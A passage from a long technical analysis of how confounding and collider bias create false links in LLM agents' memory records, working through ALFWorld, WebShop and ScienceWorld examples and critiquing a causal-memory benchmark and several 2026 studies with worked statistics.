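| World-model agent with Gemma-4-26B | 95% | 58% | 0.29 |
| BUTLER | 100% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Needed for the benchmark's case | 100% | 21% | 0.62 |

Expert runs make the figure even harder to reach, because experts rarely fail. ALFWorld's hand-coded expert solves 90.3% of the unseen games, according to Chen and Chen. If the 1,200 runs succeeded at that rate, and none of the failures were in cooling tasks, the correlation could be at most 0.15. If all 1,200 runs succeeded, the correlation would be undefined.

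The correlation more likely comes from how the case was built. *The Trap of Trajectory* fills the memory with records in which an early fridge visit and success occur together, and choosing the records can produce almost any correlation. If so, 0.62 describes a memory that the researchers assembled. The case fairly tests how an agent handles such a memory, but it doesn't show that agents would collect one by themselves.

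The case's question is also ambiguous. It asks whether a task will succeed, given that the agent visited the fridge first, and "yes" is scored as the spurious answer. But with a correlation of 0.62 in memory, "yes" is a sensible forecast for anyone who doesn't know the task type. Asking whether going to the fridge first raises the chance of success would separate a false causal belief from a good guess.

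### The visit is necessary, but the order may not be

In a cooling task, the fridge is part of the real causal path. The agent has to go there to cool the tomato, and cooling the tomato is required for success:

```
visit the fridge --> cool the tomato --> success
```

A cooling run fails if it never reaches the fridge. If the "not fridge first" group contains such runs, part of the correlation between "fridge first" and success comes from the causal effect of visiting the fridge at all, and that part should persist within the cooling family. Only the correlation between the order of the visit and success can be spurious.

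The order in which the agent searches places may also matter. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) gives the example task "put a cool tomato in microwave", in which the agent lists the fridge among the likely places to find the tomato. If the tomato is there, starting at the fridge saves a search. Chen and Chen wrote a simple script that visits places in order of how often they held the target object in the training games. It solved all 134 unseen games, more than the hand-coded expert did, in an average of 9.7 steps. The two programs also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order, but a good search order is clearly useful when an attempt ends after 50 steps. "Fridge first" may therefore be mildly useful advice for finding a tomato but may waste steps when the target is a mug. Replaying the same games with the first stop fixed would test this.

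The benchmark's ScienceWorld case has the same difficulty. In ScienceWorld, which simulates school experiments, the cue is that the agent picks up the thermometer first. The cue's correlation with success falls from 0.54 to 0.08 given that the task is a measurement, but the agent needs a thermometer to measure a temperature. The case from WebShop, a simulated online shop, is clearer because the buyer did not ask for a particular customer rating. A rating above 4.3 stars has a correlation of 0.51 with a successful purchase, which falls to 0.09 given the brand. Task difficulty can also be a shared cause, and in *When to Forget* (2026) it makes useful memories look harmful.

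### When the task type is not enough

False links can also form inside a single task type, where knowing the type doesn't prevent them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes one that nobody planted. In "examine in light" tasks, the agent must hold the object near a lit lamp. But from several successful runs, ExpeL wrote a rule that the task is complete once the lamp is lit and the object is beside it, whether or not the agent is holding the object. Given the task "look at vase under the desklamp", an agent with this rule lit the lamp beside a vase on the desk, declared the task done and failed, whereas the agent without memory succeeded.

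The structure is again a fork:

```
object is at the lamp <-- agent holds object at the lit lamp --> success
```

The shared cause here is an action that appears in the records. In one of the runs behind the rule, the lamp was on from the fourth turn with a pencil next to it, but the episode continued until the agent picked up the pencil in the eighth turn. Comparing those turns would have revealed the link between picking up the pencil and the end of the episode. The later agent, however, read the rule, which left out that action.

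Summaries can lose the task type in the same way. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had language models distil lessons from ALFWorld trajectories, 128 for each of the six task types. Lessons were more useful when drawn from each type separately than from all the types together. One reason they give is that a model may drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, so the lesson interferes with neighbouring tasks. For example, if "in heating tasks, take the food to the microwave" is shortened to "take the food to the microwave", an agent that reads the lesson can no longer adjust for the task type, even though the original trajectories recorded it.

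## What changes when the shared cause was never recorded?

If a summary drops the task type, the original trajectories still contain it. In the spiral example from *The Trap of Trajectory*, good tuning leads agents both to spiral and to succeed, but nobody logged the tuning, so it can't be recovered from the records. The benchmark question, posed after the third step of a task, is whether the agent should keep exploring in a spiral, given its past memories.

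### Two explanations for the same records

The counts from the microwave example work here too. Suppose that well-tuned agents make 100 attempts and poorly tuned agents make another 100. Of the well-tuned agents' attempts, 90 use a spiral, compared with 10 of the others. Well-tuned agents succeed 80% of the time and poorly tuned ones 10%, however they explore. Without the tuning, the records come down to this:

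| Exploration | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 100 | 73 |
| Other | 100 | 17 |

The same table would appear if all the agents were equally well tuned, each tossed a coin to decide how to explore, and spiralling itself raised the success rate from 17% to 73%.

```
Only tuning matters        spiral <-- tuning --> success
Only the spiral matters    spiral --> success
```

No statistical test on these records can distinguish the two explanations, because both predict exactly the same counts. A million more attempts would only make the estimates of the same two percentages more precise. Back-door adjustment doesn't help either, because it requires data on the tuning.

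The explanations do differ in what would happen if someone tossed a coin before every attempt and made the agent explore accordingly:

| If a coin decides | Success with a spiral | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Only tuning matters | 45% | 45% |
| Only the spiral matters | 73% | 17% |

The 45% is the same average as in the microwave example, because the coin splits the well-tuned agents evenly between the two groups.

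The records do limit how large the effect of spiralling could be. Half of all attempts used a spiral, and 36.5% of all attempts both used one and succeeded. If every attempt had used a spiral, the success rate would have been between 36.5%, if the other half had all failed, and 86.5%, if they had all succeeded. By the same reasoning, the success rate without any spirals would have been between 8.5% and 58.5%. The effect of spiralling is therefore between −22 and +78 percentage points, so without further assumptions the records don't show whether it helps or hurts.

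As with the fridge question, the benchmark scores a sensible answer as spurious, in this case "yes, keep spiralling". The agent loses nothing by spiralling if only tuning matters, and gains 56 points if the spiral matters, so "yes" is reasonable unless the agent has reason to think spirals are slow or harmful. The parallel ScienceWorld question, whether systematic note-taking is necessary for success, is fairer. The hidden cause there is the agent's scientific literacy. An agent can answer "no" from what it knows about melting chocolate, whatever its memory contains.

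### Setting the cue at random

The same problem can arise when a program decides what to write to memory. *MMLA* (2026) describes a system that writes a case to memory only when a verifier is confident, but doesn't record the confidence. The cases it writes later turn out better than the others. Writing them may have helped, or the verifier may have been confident about cases that were going well anyway. *MMLA* lists three ways to tell which: randomise the writing, adjust for a recorded confounder, or use an instrument. An instrument is something that changes whether the system writes but affects the result in no other way, such as a server fault that loses one write in ten at random.

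The context usually has six memory slots, and Behnam and Wang reserve some of them for memories that the program draws at random. With 90 tasks, two reserved slots and a pool of 32 memories, each memory appears at random five or six times if the program distributes the appearances evenly. Independent draws would leave about a third of the pool with fewer than five. Because chance decides which tasks get a memory, they can estimate a memory's effect as the average result with it minus the average result without it.

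In the household, this would show whether reading a record of a spiral helps the next agent, but not whether spiralling helps, because the record also lists commands and where things were, and either could be useful. Testing the spiral itself requires making agents explore that way.

### A stand-in for the missing cause

A hidden cause often leaves a rough trace. Suppose whoever started each run labeled it "tuned" or "untuned", and the label is right 80% of the time. Adjusting for the label may not remove most of the false link, even though the label is usually right.

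| Label | Spiral attempts | Success | Other attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuned" | 74 | 78.1% | 26 | 31.5% |
| "Untuned" | 26 | 58.5% | 74 | 11.9% |

The difference is 46.6 points under either label, so adjusting for the label lowers the apparent effect only from 0.56 to about 0.47, although the true effect is zero. This happens because the spiral is a better sign of tuning than the label is. Among attempts labelled "tuned", 72 of the 74 spiral attempts come from well-tuned agents, compared with 8 of the 26 others. Even a label that is right 95% of the time would leave a difference of 0.22.

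The adjustment moves the figure in the right direction under certain conditions. Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, prove that the adjusted figure lies between the raw one and the true one if errors in the label are unrelated to the exploration or the result once the tuning is known. Better tuning must also never make a spiral less likely, and it must affect success in the same direction for both ways of exploring. If the tuning and the label each take only two values, the only other requirement is that they be correlated. In *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (2020), the adjusted figure also fell between the raw and true ones in most randomly generated examples, though only half of them met the paper's condition for it. These results don't guarantee that the remaining error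 is small.

### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis leaves the hidden cause hidden and works out how strong it would have to be to explain the association. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, use two ratios. For the household, R₁ is how many times as common good tuning is among spiral attempts as among the others. R₂ is how many times as often well-tuned agents succeed as poorly tuned ones that explore in the same way. If spiralling has no effect, the hidden cause can make success at most B times as frequent with a spiral as without:

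B = R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

In the records, success is 73/17 = 4.29 times as frequent with a spiral. If R₁ and R₂ are equal, each must be at least 4.29 + √(4.29 × 3.29), or about 8.05, to explain all of this. In the invented example, R₁ and R₂ are 9 and 8, which gives B = 4.5, so even a hidden cause this extreme is only just strong enough to explain the ratio of 4.29.

B is always smaller than either ratio, so a limit on one ratio also limits B. If the operator knows that the best agents in the log succeed at most three times as often as the worst, whichever way they explore, tuning alone cannot explain an observed ratio of 4.29. Spiralling must then multiply the success rate by at least 4.29/3, or 1.43.

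This kind of argument goes back to the debate over smoking and lung cancer, in which Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used a simpler version. The argument depends on outside knowledge of how much agents differ. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out that the threshold measures how strong a hidden cause would need to be, but not how likely such a cause is. The paper proposes instead calculating the probability that the confounding exceeds the threshold.

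### Looking for the hidden cause somewhere else

A negative control is a variable for which the true effect is known to be zero, so any association must have another source. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a negative-control outcome must not be an effect of the exposure, here the spiral, and must share the hidden causes that might link the spiral to success.

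Whether the agent's first command is valid could reveal differences in tuning, if the agent types it before it starts to explore. Tuning can then affect the command, but later exploration cannot. Suppose well-tuned agents type a valid first command 90% of the time and poorly tuned ones 50%. Then 86% of spiral attempts begin with a valid command, compared with 54% of the others. If all the agents were equally well tuned, there would be no such gap.

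A gap does not prove that tuning explains the link between spirals and success. According to *Negative controls*, a gap can also come from selection or measurement error, and a result near zero can hide two biases that cancel. Selection could produce the gap without any hidden cause if the memory keeps only some attempts.

A second control can sometimes correct the estimate as well. Suppose well-tuned agents tend to type in lower case and the simulator ignores capitalization. Among attempts with the same kind of exploration, letter case is then linked to success and to valid first commands only through tuning. Good tuning raises success by 70 points and valid first commands by 40, so letter case's link with success is 70/40 = 1.75 times its link with valid first commands. An analyst can calculate this ratio from the records without knowing the tuning. Multiplying the 32-point gap in valid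 first commands by 1.75 gives 56 points, which is the entire difference in success.

The calculation works because I gave the agents only two levels of tuning, but real tuning has many. According to Zhang and Lee, such methods cannot be applied when a discrete hidden cause has more levels than the control.

### What the benchmark's test of the spiral can show

As a test of the hidden cause, *The Trap of Trajectory* reports that spiral exploration and success remain correlated in trajectories where exploration is fixed while other attributes vary. That correlation cannot exist, because calculating it requires attempts that differ in how the agent explored. If every attempt is a spiral, the formula divides zero by zero.

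The test may have found that success still varies among the spiral attempts. This would show only that something besides the spiral affects success, because 27 of the 100 spiral attempts fail under either explanation. Or the test may have found that the correlation persisted when the other recorded attributes were changed and exploration was free to vary. That would rule out those attributes as the source of the correlation, but the correlation would also persist if spiralling had a real effect.

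A better test would run the same agents on the same games twice, once with a spiral and once without. If the success rates were equal, spiralling would have no effect on average, and the correlation would have to come from a hidden cause, selection or chance. This test is possible in ALFWorld, but the agents would have to choose their commands again rather than replay the recorded ones, because an agent that searches in a different order sees different things.

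The paper's general validation rule conflicts with the spiral test. The rule drops a pair of variables if their association persists with the confounder fixed, and where the confounder is hidden, it fixes a measured stand-in. But a false association mostly persists when the stand-in is imperfect. In the spiral test, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.47. Applied strictly, the rule would discard many real cases of unmeasured confounding and keep those where the stand-in was nearly as good as the cause. The paper nevertheless counts 1,024 validated pairs of this type in ALFWorld.

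In WebShop, the paper treats the opposite result as confirmation. The cue is the word "premium" in a product description, and the hidden cause is the seller's marketing budget. With descriptions fixed and budgets varying, the paper finds no correlation between budget and successful purchases. But if budgets drove success, they should still predict it when the descriptions are the same. The test also requires the budgets, which the paper says are missing from the catalogue.

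The paper reports that FCI, a search algorithm that allows for hidden causes, detected one shared by the spiral and success in its expert runs. But if a single expert program made all those runs, the program's quality never varied, so it cannot explain why some runs succeeded and others failed.

### Preferences that shape what memory holds

Two studies from 2026 trace a preference through an agent's memory, and both look at first like unmeasured confounding. In *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026), an agent writes four answers to each of 20 open-ended questions, and an evaluator that favours long answers picks which one to store. A second agent uses these memories to answer new questions. Liu compares its scores with those it gets when an unbiased evaluator picks the stored answers.

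With DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance between the two sets of scores was 13.18, and 2.03 when a language model had merged and summarised the memories. With DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.00. The distance was also 0.00 in all 15 controlled runs with an evaluator that favoured appeals to authority.

These numbers are hard to interpret. Liu defines scores as lying between 0 and 1, so the distance could not exceed 1, and 13.18 must be on some other scale. The exact zeros may be due to the temperature setting, though Liu attributes them to newer models resisting the bias. All the experiments used a temperature of zero, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. If the four answers were identical, both evaluators would have stored the same one, and the two memories would not have differed.

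The evaluator's taste is a hidden influence, but it works by choosing among finished answers. Length and quality both raise the score, and only the answer with the top score enters the memory:

```
length --> stored <-- quality
```

This is a collider. It would be unmeasured confounding if the same taste also determined whether the later answers succeed, but the second agent in Liu's motivating example has an unbiased evaluator. Liu does mention a possible hidden factor. The chosen answers may also be more fluent or coherent, so the second agent may be copying more than their length.

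Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, put prejudice directly into the stored text. They gave six models, each with three memory systems, a series of 100 questions. In some runs, another model rewrote up to 30% of the questions so that the user asked them as part of a prejudiced story. After every 20 questions, the models rated people, for example by predicting their salaries, in scenarios that differed only in an attribute such as race or age.

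The gaps between groups grew in larger open models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 but stayed fairly flat in GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. When the stories contained only one kind of prejudice, the gaps also grew in 70.19% of the comparisons for other kinds of prejudice, whereas random drift would produce growth in about half.

Here the model reads the prejudice in its memory and decides differently because of it. This effect is the arrow from X to A. Ma and colleagues chose at random which questions to rewrite, so no hidden cause links the stories to the right decision. A user's unspoken prejudice would be a hidden cause if it shaped both the stories in memory and the hiring decisions the user later approved.

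Ma and colleagues' proposed remedy also depends on the prejudice being in the text. A separate model reads the retrieved memories and labels any bias it finds. In tests of DeepSeek-V3.1 with a memory system called Mem0, labels from DeepSeek-V3.1 itself cut the growth in the gaps from 5.65 to 2.55. With labels from the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the growth was 6.25, slightly worse than with no labels. Neither model could label how an agent was tuned in the spiral example, because the records don't mention it.

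## How can choosing which records to keep create a link that was not there?

With either kind of confounding, the false link exists in the full set of attempts. In collider bias, filtering the attempts creates it.

Joseph Berkson described the effect in 1946, using diabetes and gallbladder inflammation as his example. Suppose the two are unrelated in the population, but either can put a person in hospital. As *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* explains, the hospital then has many patients with one of the conditions and very few with both, while people with neither mostly stay at home. A patient with a healthy gallbladder is probably there because of diabetes, so among patients each condition seems to protect against the other. But Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) note in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* that the link in Berkson's example can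 also be positive, depending on how people come to be in the hospital sample.

### Two ways to a short run

In the household version from *The Trap of Trajectory*, a lucky pickup at countertop 3 (X) and efficient cooling (Z) both shorten a run, and the memory search prefers runs of fewer than 8 steps. Suppose an agent makes 400 runs, 100 for each of the four combinations of X and Z, and either advantage alone brings a run under 8 steps.

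| Pickup at countertop 3 | Efficient cooling | All runs | Runs under 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 100 | 100 |
| yes | no | 100 | 100 |
| no | yes | 100 | 100 |
| no | no | 100 | 0 |

Over all 400 runs, the agent cooled efficiently in half of the runs from countertop 3 and in half of the others. Among the 300 short runs, it's still half for countertop 3, but now it's every one of the others. The correlation is

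(P(X and Z) − P(X) P(Z)) / √(P(X)(1 − P(X)) P(Z)(1 − P(Z))) = (1/3 − 4/9) / (2/9) = −0.5

In the benchmark, countertop 3 falsely seems to favour success. Keeping only the short runs can create the opposite false link. Suppose that, wherever the tomato was, 90% of runs with efficient cooling succeed and 50% of the other runs do. Over all the runs, the success rate is 70% with or without countertop 3. Among the short runs, it is 70% with countertop 3 and 90% without. An agent that compared the short runs carefully would conclude that countertop 3 is a bad place to pick up a tomato.

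### Which filters make the link positive?

Let s₁₀ be the chance that the filter keeps a run from countertop 3 without efficient cooling, and define s₁₁, s₀₁ and s₀₀ in the same way, with X first. Because X and Z are independent over all runs, the share of kept runs with a given combination is

P(x, z | kept) = P(x) P(z) s_xz / P(kept)

The odds ratio divides the odds of efficient cooling with countertop 3 by the odds without it, so 1 means no link and a value below 1 means a negative one. Among the kept runs it is

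P(1,1 | kept) P(0,0 | kept) / (P(1,0 | kept) P(0,1 | kept)) = s₁₁s₀₀ / (s₁₀s₀₁)

All the other terms cancel. How common countertop 3 or efficient cooling is makes no difference to the odds ratio, which depends only on the filter. These three filters all favour runs with either advantage:

| s₁₁, s₁₀, s₀₁, s₀₀ | Odds ratio | Efficient cooling among kept runs from countertop 3 | Among other kept runs |
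|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.36 | 64% | 83% |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.25 | 82% | 67% |

The percentages assume equal numbers of runs for each combination. With the first filter, each advantage adds 40 percentage points to the chance of being kept, and the link is negative. With the second, each advantage doubles the chance, and no link appears even though the filter is a collider. The faithfulness assumption rules out exact cancellations like this one. With the third, either advantage alone doubles the chance, but both together multiply it by nine, and the link is positive.

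*Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2023) covers the case where X and Z were already linked. The filter then multiplies the original odds ratio by the same factor. The first filter would change an odds ratio of 2 to 0.72, turning a positive link negative. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* warns of such reversals in data from hospital patients.

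A negative link can also appear among the runs the filter rejected. Under the second filter, the odds ratio among rejected runs is 0.2 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.44. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if both causes always raise the chance of being kept, the link must be negative among the kept cases, the rejected cases or both.

A limit on the number of steps usually acts like the first filter. Suppose runs with neither advantage take 12 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 3 and a bell-shaped spread, and each advantage saves 3 steps. The chance of finishing in under 8 steps is then 75% with both advantages, 37% with one and 9% with neither, so the odds ratio is about 0.5. The first saving multiplies the chance by about four and the second by about two. Other numbers also give a negative link as long as the savings add up and the spread is bell-shaped, because the logarithm of a bell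 curve's cumulative probability rises more and more slowly.

A positive link requires that one advantage help little without the other. For example, only runs with both advantages might be short enough for the search to favour. If the search returned those runs with probability 0.9 and every other run with probability 0.1, whatever its length, the odds ratio would be 9. *The Trap of Trajectory* calls countertop 3 a lucky pickup spot, but if it were an inconvenient one, the link could also be positive, because a run from there would need efficient cooling to stay short.

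The paper's other three examples of collider bias have the same problem with the sign. LoCoMo is a set of long conversations between pairs of speakers, with questions about the conversations.

| Data set | Cue | Other cause | Filter | Answer scored as spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | the experiment is in a kitchen | correct heating | under 10 steps | a task in a laboratory will fail |
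| LoCoMo | Alice watches guitar tutorials | daily practice of scales | sessions with much talk of music | her next session will discuss scales |
| WebShop | a low price | the product meets the buyer's requirements | top three search results | a cheap, top-ranked product has the required capacity |

In each example, both causes help a record through the filter, so the link between them should ordinarily be negative. A cheap product may rank high because of its price, so it is less likely to meet the requirements than an expensive product of the same rank. An agent misled by collider bias would therefore tend to doubt the cheap product. An agent that trusts it may have noticed, correctly, that top-ranked products are often suitable. So the benchmark's collider scores may include errors, and some reasonable guesses, that have little to do with colliders.

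An agent that copies whatever is common in its records could also favour countertop 3, which appears in 200 of the 300 short runs, compared with 200 of all 400 runs. Picking up the tomato there does save steps in this example, so the preference would not reflect a false belief about speed.

### Checking the pickup-spot link

*The Trap of Trajectory* reports two checks on the pickup-spot example. In one, the researchers removed the step filter and the correlation disappeared. Removing the filter is the right test for collider bias. Adding back the 100 long runs in the first table likewise changes the correlation from −0.5 to 0.

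In the other check, the correlation disappeared when the step count was fixed. Nobody can set the step count separately from the agent's commands, so fixing it presumably means comparing runs of equal length. This conditions on the collider, which should strengthen the correlation rather than remove it. Suppose runs take exactly 12 steps with neither advantage, 9 with one and 6 with both. Every 9-step run then has exactly one advantage, so the correlation between the two advantages among those runs is −1.

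The filter does not fit the data either. It would keep the six-step tomato run, but the paper gives 9 steps as the minimum for an ALFWorld trajectory. As with the fridge example, the researchers may have written the records to suit the case.

### A memory of nothing but successes

In ALFWorld, selecting very short runs mostly selects successful ones. A run usually ends early because the agent has completed the task, whereas a failing agent tends to continue until it runs out of steps. If the search returned only short runs, the records would contain few failures, perhaps none.

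Some developers deliberately store only successes, and selective storage helped the agents that Xiong and colleagues tested. *The Trap of Trajectory* gives success-only storage as its general case of collider bias in memory. In its account, the content of an entry (X) and the outcome (Y) both affect whether the entry is stored, which links X to Y among the stored entries.

But if every stored run succeeded, Y has only one value in memory and cannot correlate with anything. What the agent lacks is the failures. Suppose its memory holds 80 successes that began at the fridge and 20 that began elsewhere. At least three histories could have produced it:

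| Effect of starting at the fridge | Attempts from the fridge | Attempts from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 100, of which 80% succeeded | 100, of which 20% succeeded |
| None | 160, of which 50% succeeded | 40, of which 50% succeeded |
| Harmful | 400, of which 20% succeeded | 25, of which 80% succeeded |

The stored runs are the same in all three cases. If an agent decides to start at the fridge because most of its successes began there, it is assuming that it tried both starts about equally often. If it already had a habit of starting at the fridge, most of its successes would begin there even if the habit didn't help.

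*MemGuard* (2026), which describes a system for checking what goes into memory, gives an example from the web. An agent learns to edit the first row after filtering a table, and later edits the wrong row when a table is ordered differently. A failed attempt on such a table would expose the mistake, but a memory that keeps only successes would discard that attempt. Wang and colleagues describe a memory that also keeps failures. In their constructed household example, a language model compares a success with three kinds of failure, such as trying to heat an object without holding it, and writes rules for what to avoid.

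Storage is a collider between the cue X and the outcome Y only if both affect it. Success-only storage therefore doesn't create a collider by itself, because the cue must also change the chance of storage among runs with the same outcome. Suppose a looser filter keeps 90% of successes and 10% of failures, regardless of what else the records contain. With Y in place of Z, the odds ratio is 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.9) = 1, so a cue that was unrelated to success over all runs remains unrelated to it in memory.

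An LLM judge can supply the missing arrow if it reacts to how a record is written. Suppose half of all runs succeed, whether their reports are long or short, and the judge approves them at these rates:

| | Successful runs approved | Failed runs approved | Share of stored runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long report | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Short report | 80% | 10% | 89% |

The odds ratio is 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.19. Because the judge favors long reports, it lets more of the failed ones into memory, which makes long reports look bad there.

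Filtering by success can also link two real causes of success to each other. If a good search order and careful cooling each help an agent succeed, a success that lacked one is more likely to have had the other, much as in Berkson's hospital. An agent that studies only its successes can therefore miss the value of a useful cue, though this effect does not make a useless cue look useful.

### Filters at writing and filters at retrieval

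Success-only storage limits which runs enter the store, while the pickup-spot filter limits which stored runs the agent reads at retrieval. According to *The Trap of Trajectory*, some systems also filter by success at retrieval, for instance by following only the links in a graph memory that lead to successful runs.

The agent can't tell whether a link comes from the filter at writing or the one at retrieval, because it sees only the runs that pass both. But a retrieval filter leaves the excluded runs in the store, so a developer can search again without the filter and see whether the link disappears. With a filter at writing, the same comparison requires a separate log of all attempts, or new attempts. Fixing one filter also doesn't fix the other. For example, the paper's proposed rule of storing whatever is new, regardless of the outcome, would not stop a search from selecting short runs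 more often.

If a run enters the store with chance w and the search then returns it with chance r, its overall chance is s = wr, so the odds ratio for s is the product of the odds ratios for w and r. For example, a writing filter with an odds ratio of 0.36 followed by a retrieval filter with an odds ratio of 2.25 gives a combined odds ratio of 0.81. Two filters can nearly cancel, and removing only one then makes the false link stronger.

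If a developer knows the chance s that each run is kept, weighting each kept run by 1/s undoes the bias. Under the first filter above, 100 runs of each combination leave 90, 50, 50 and 10, and weighting brings each count back to 100. Weighting cannot restore a combination that the filter never keeps, such as the long runs in the original example. The chances may also have to be estimated from data, and Gkatzionis and colleagues warn that analysts often leave the interaction between the two causes out of the model. That interaction determines the whole bias on the odds-ratio scale.

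### Agents that see only the surviving drones

In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much filtered records harm an agent's decisions. The agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven parts, including the engine, wings and antenna. It can try out up to 200 drones in at most 10 batches, then submits one design for a fleet of 1,000 and is scored on the share that survives. In most of the 14 scenarios, the agent can see damage only on drones that came back.

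In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, and storms often destroy the antenna. Drones with broken antennas are therefore more likely to survive, and the agent sees many of them. The best design leaves the antenna unprotected and has a survival rate of about 82%, even though the obvious response to seeing so many broken antennas is to strengthen them.

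Over 30 models, removing the selection bias raised the average survival rate:

| | With selection bias | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that act over many turns | 63.8% | 72.5% | 8.7 points |
| Models that submit a design in one turn | 65.4% | 72.6% | 7.2 points |

The comparison may overstate the effect of selection. Only two of the 14 scenarios lack selection bias, and many of the other 12 add another difficulty, such as a hidden confounder, noisy measurements or a misleading starting design. If the figures with selection bias average over all 12, those difficulties account for part of the gap.

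Chen and colleagues suggest that the multi-turn agents lost more because biased observations led to biased trials, which produced more biased data. People worry about this feedback loop in agent memory, but the evidence for it here is a 1.5-point difference between two set-ups that also differ in their tools and instructions. Chen and colleagues caution against treating the two as a controlled comparison.

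The antenna scenario is closer to success-only storage than to the pickup-spot example. Losing the antenna helps a drone survive, so the broken antennas among the survivors reflect a real effect, not a spurious correlation. The agent mistakes the damage for a weakness. The drones that would correct this mistake were lost with their antennas intact, so they are missing from the damage records.

However, the agents also learned how many drones survived each trial, so they could compare designs directly instead of relying only on those records. Some found a good design this way and then abandoned it. In 9.7% of 504 multi-turn runs of the antenna scenarios, the agent tried an antenna protection of 5 or less, on a scale up to 50, but submitted a design with 10 or more.

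### Lessons from lucky and unlucky runs

Keeping failures makes comparison possible, but an agent can also conclude too much from a single failure. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in *Lessons from Luck* with 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two interchangeable tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, one tool worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

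In the experiment, a scripted run used one of the tools and was assigned either a success or a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from the run, following instructions adapted from ReasoningBank, a memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model read the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, then chose a tool for the next run. The runs had not been filtered, so any link between the choice of tool and this one result was due to chance.

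When the better tool had failed by chance, the 11 models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson from that failure. They did so in 0.4% of cases with an irrelevant memory item and 0.4% with a lesson written from a success, although the log was the same in all three conditions. When the previous run had succeeded, the models chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases after reading the lesson from a failure, so both the lesson and the reported failure were needed to change the choice.

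Part of this may be reasonable caution, because a recent error can mean that a tool is broken. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, which rules out that explanation. The effect in those tasks was 4.2 percentage points, compared with 18.1 in the other half. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these comparisons, whereas Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 39.1% of cases after a chance failure and the lesson from it.

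The instructions for writing lessons may be part of the cause. After a failure, they tell the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which implies that the agent did something wrong. When Nakayashiki added a note telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, the share of worse choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with a single instruction for both successes and failures that allowed the model to say nothing needed to change. Neither change helped Mistral Large 4 noticeably. All the errors in the experiment were temporary, so it is unknown whether these changes would also stop an agent from learning that a tool has really broken.

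Lucky successes did almost no harm. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, the models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant item. But the models could see a log that counted every earlier failure of that tool. The experiment did not test agents whose memory holds only successes, which would have no such log.

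## How can the three patterns be told apart in an agent's records?

Suppose a developer notices that attempts in memory that share a cue succeed more often than the rest. To help explain the link, the developer can adjust for other recorded variables, set the cue at random in new attempts, or add back the records that a filter left out.

| Source of the link | After adjusting for recorded variables | After setting the cue at random | After adding back the excluded records |
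|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit confounding | disappears, if the shared cause is among them | disappears | remains |
| Unmeasured confounding | remains, at least in part | disappears | remains |
| Collider bias | usually remains | disappears, unless a filter selects the new records too | disappears |
| The cue causes the outcome | remains, unless the adjustment includes a step between the two | remains | remains |

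The last row is the main alternative to the other three. A hidden cause and a real effect differ only in the third column, which is why the spiral example needed new attempts. The first check takes the least effort because it needs only the existing records, but it is also the easiest to misread.

Adjustment can even remove a link created by collider bias. Among the short runs in the pickup-spot example, 70% of those from countertop 3 succeeded, compared with 90% of the others. If the records also show which runs cooled the tomato efficiently, adjusting for efficiency removes the link, because 90% of the efficient short runs succeed wherever the tomato was. A developer who had only the short runs could easily mistake this for explicit confounding, with efficient cooling as the shared cause.

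### Why the counts cannot separate a fork from a chain

Adjustment can also make a real effect disappear, so a chain behaves like a fork in this respect. A fridge visit causes success by cooling the tomato, but among runs that ended with a cool tomato, a visit no longer predicts success.

The two shapes allow exactly the same data:

Fork, X ← C → Y: P(x, c, y) = P(c) P(x | c) P(y | c)

Chain, X → C → Y: P(x, c, y) = P(x) P(c | x) P(y | c)

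The first two factors on each line multiply to P(x, c), so any table of counts that fits one shape also fits the other. In the microwave example, under the fork, the task type determines which record the search returns. Under the chain, the same 200 tasks would mean that retrieving a microwave record turns the task into a heating task 90% of the time. If a programmer pasted a microwave record into every task, the microwave would be the right choice in 45% of tasks under the fork and 73% under the chain. Knowing that the task comes before the search is enough to rule out the chain, which no analysis of the counts could do.

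*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) groups the fork with the chains in both directions because all three imply the same single independence. A collider implies a different one, so it is the only one of these shapes that independence tests can identify without outside knowledge, and they can do so only if the data are unfiltered.

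### Adjusting for the wrong variable

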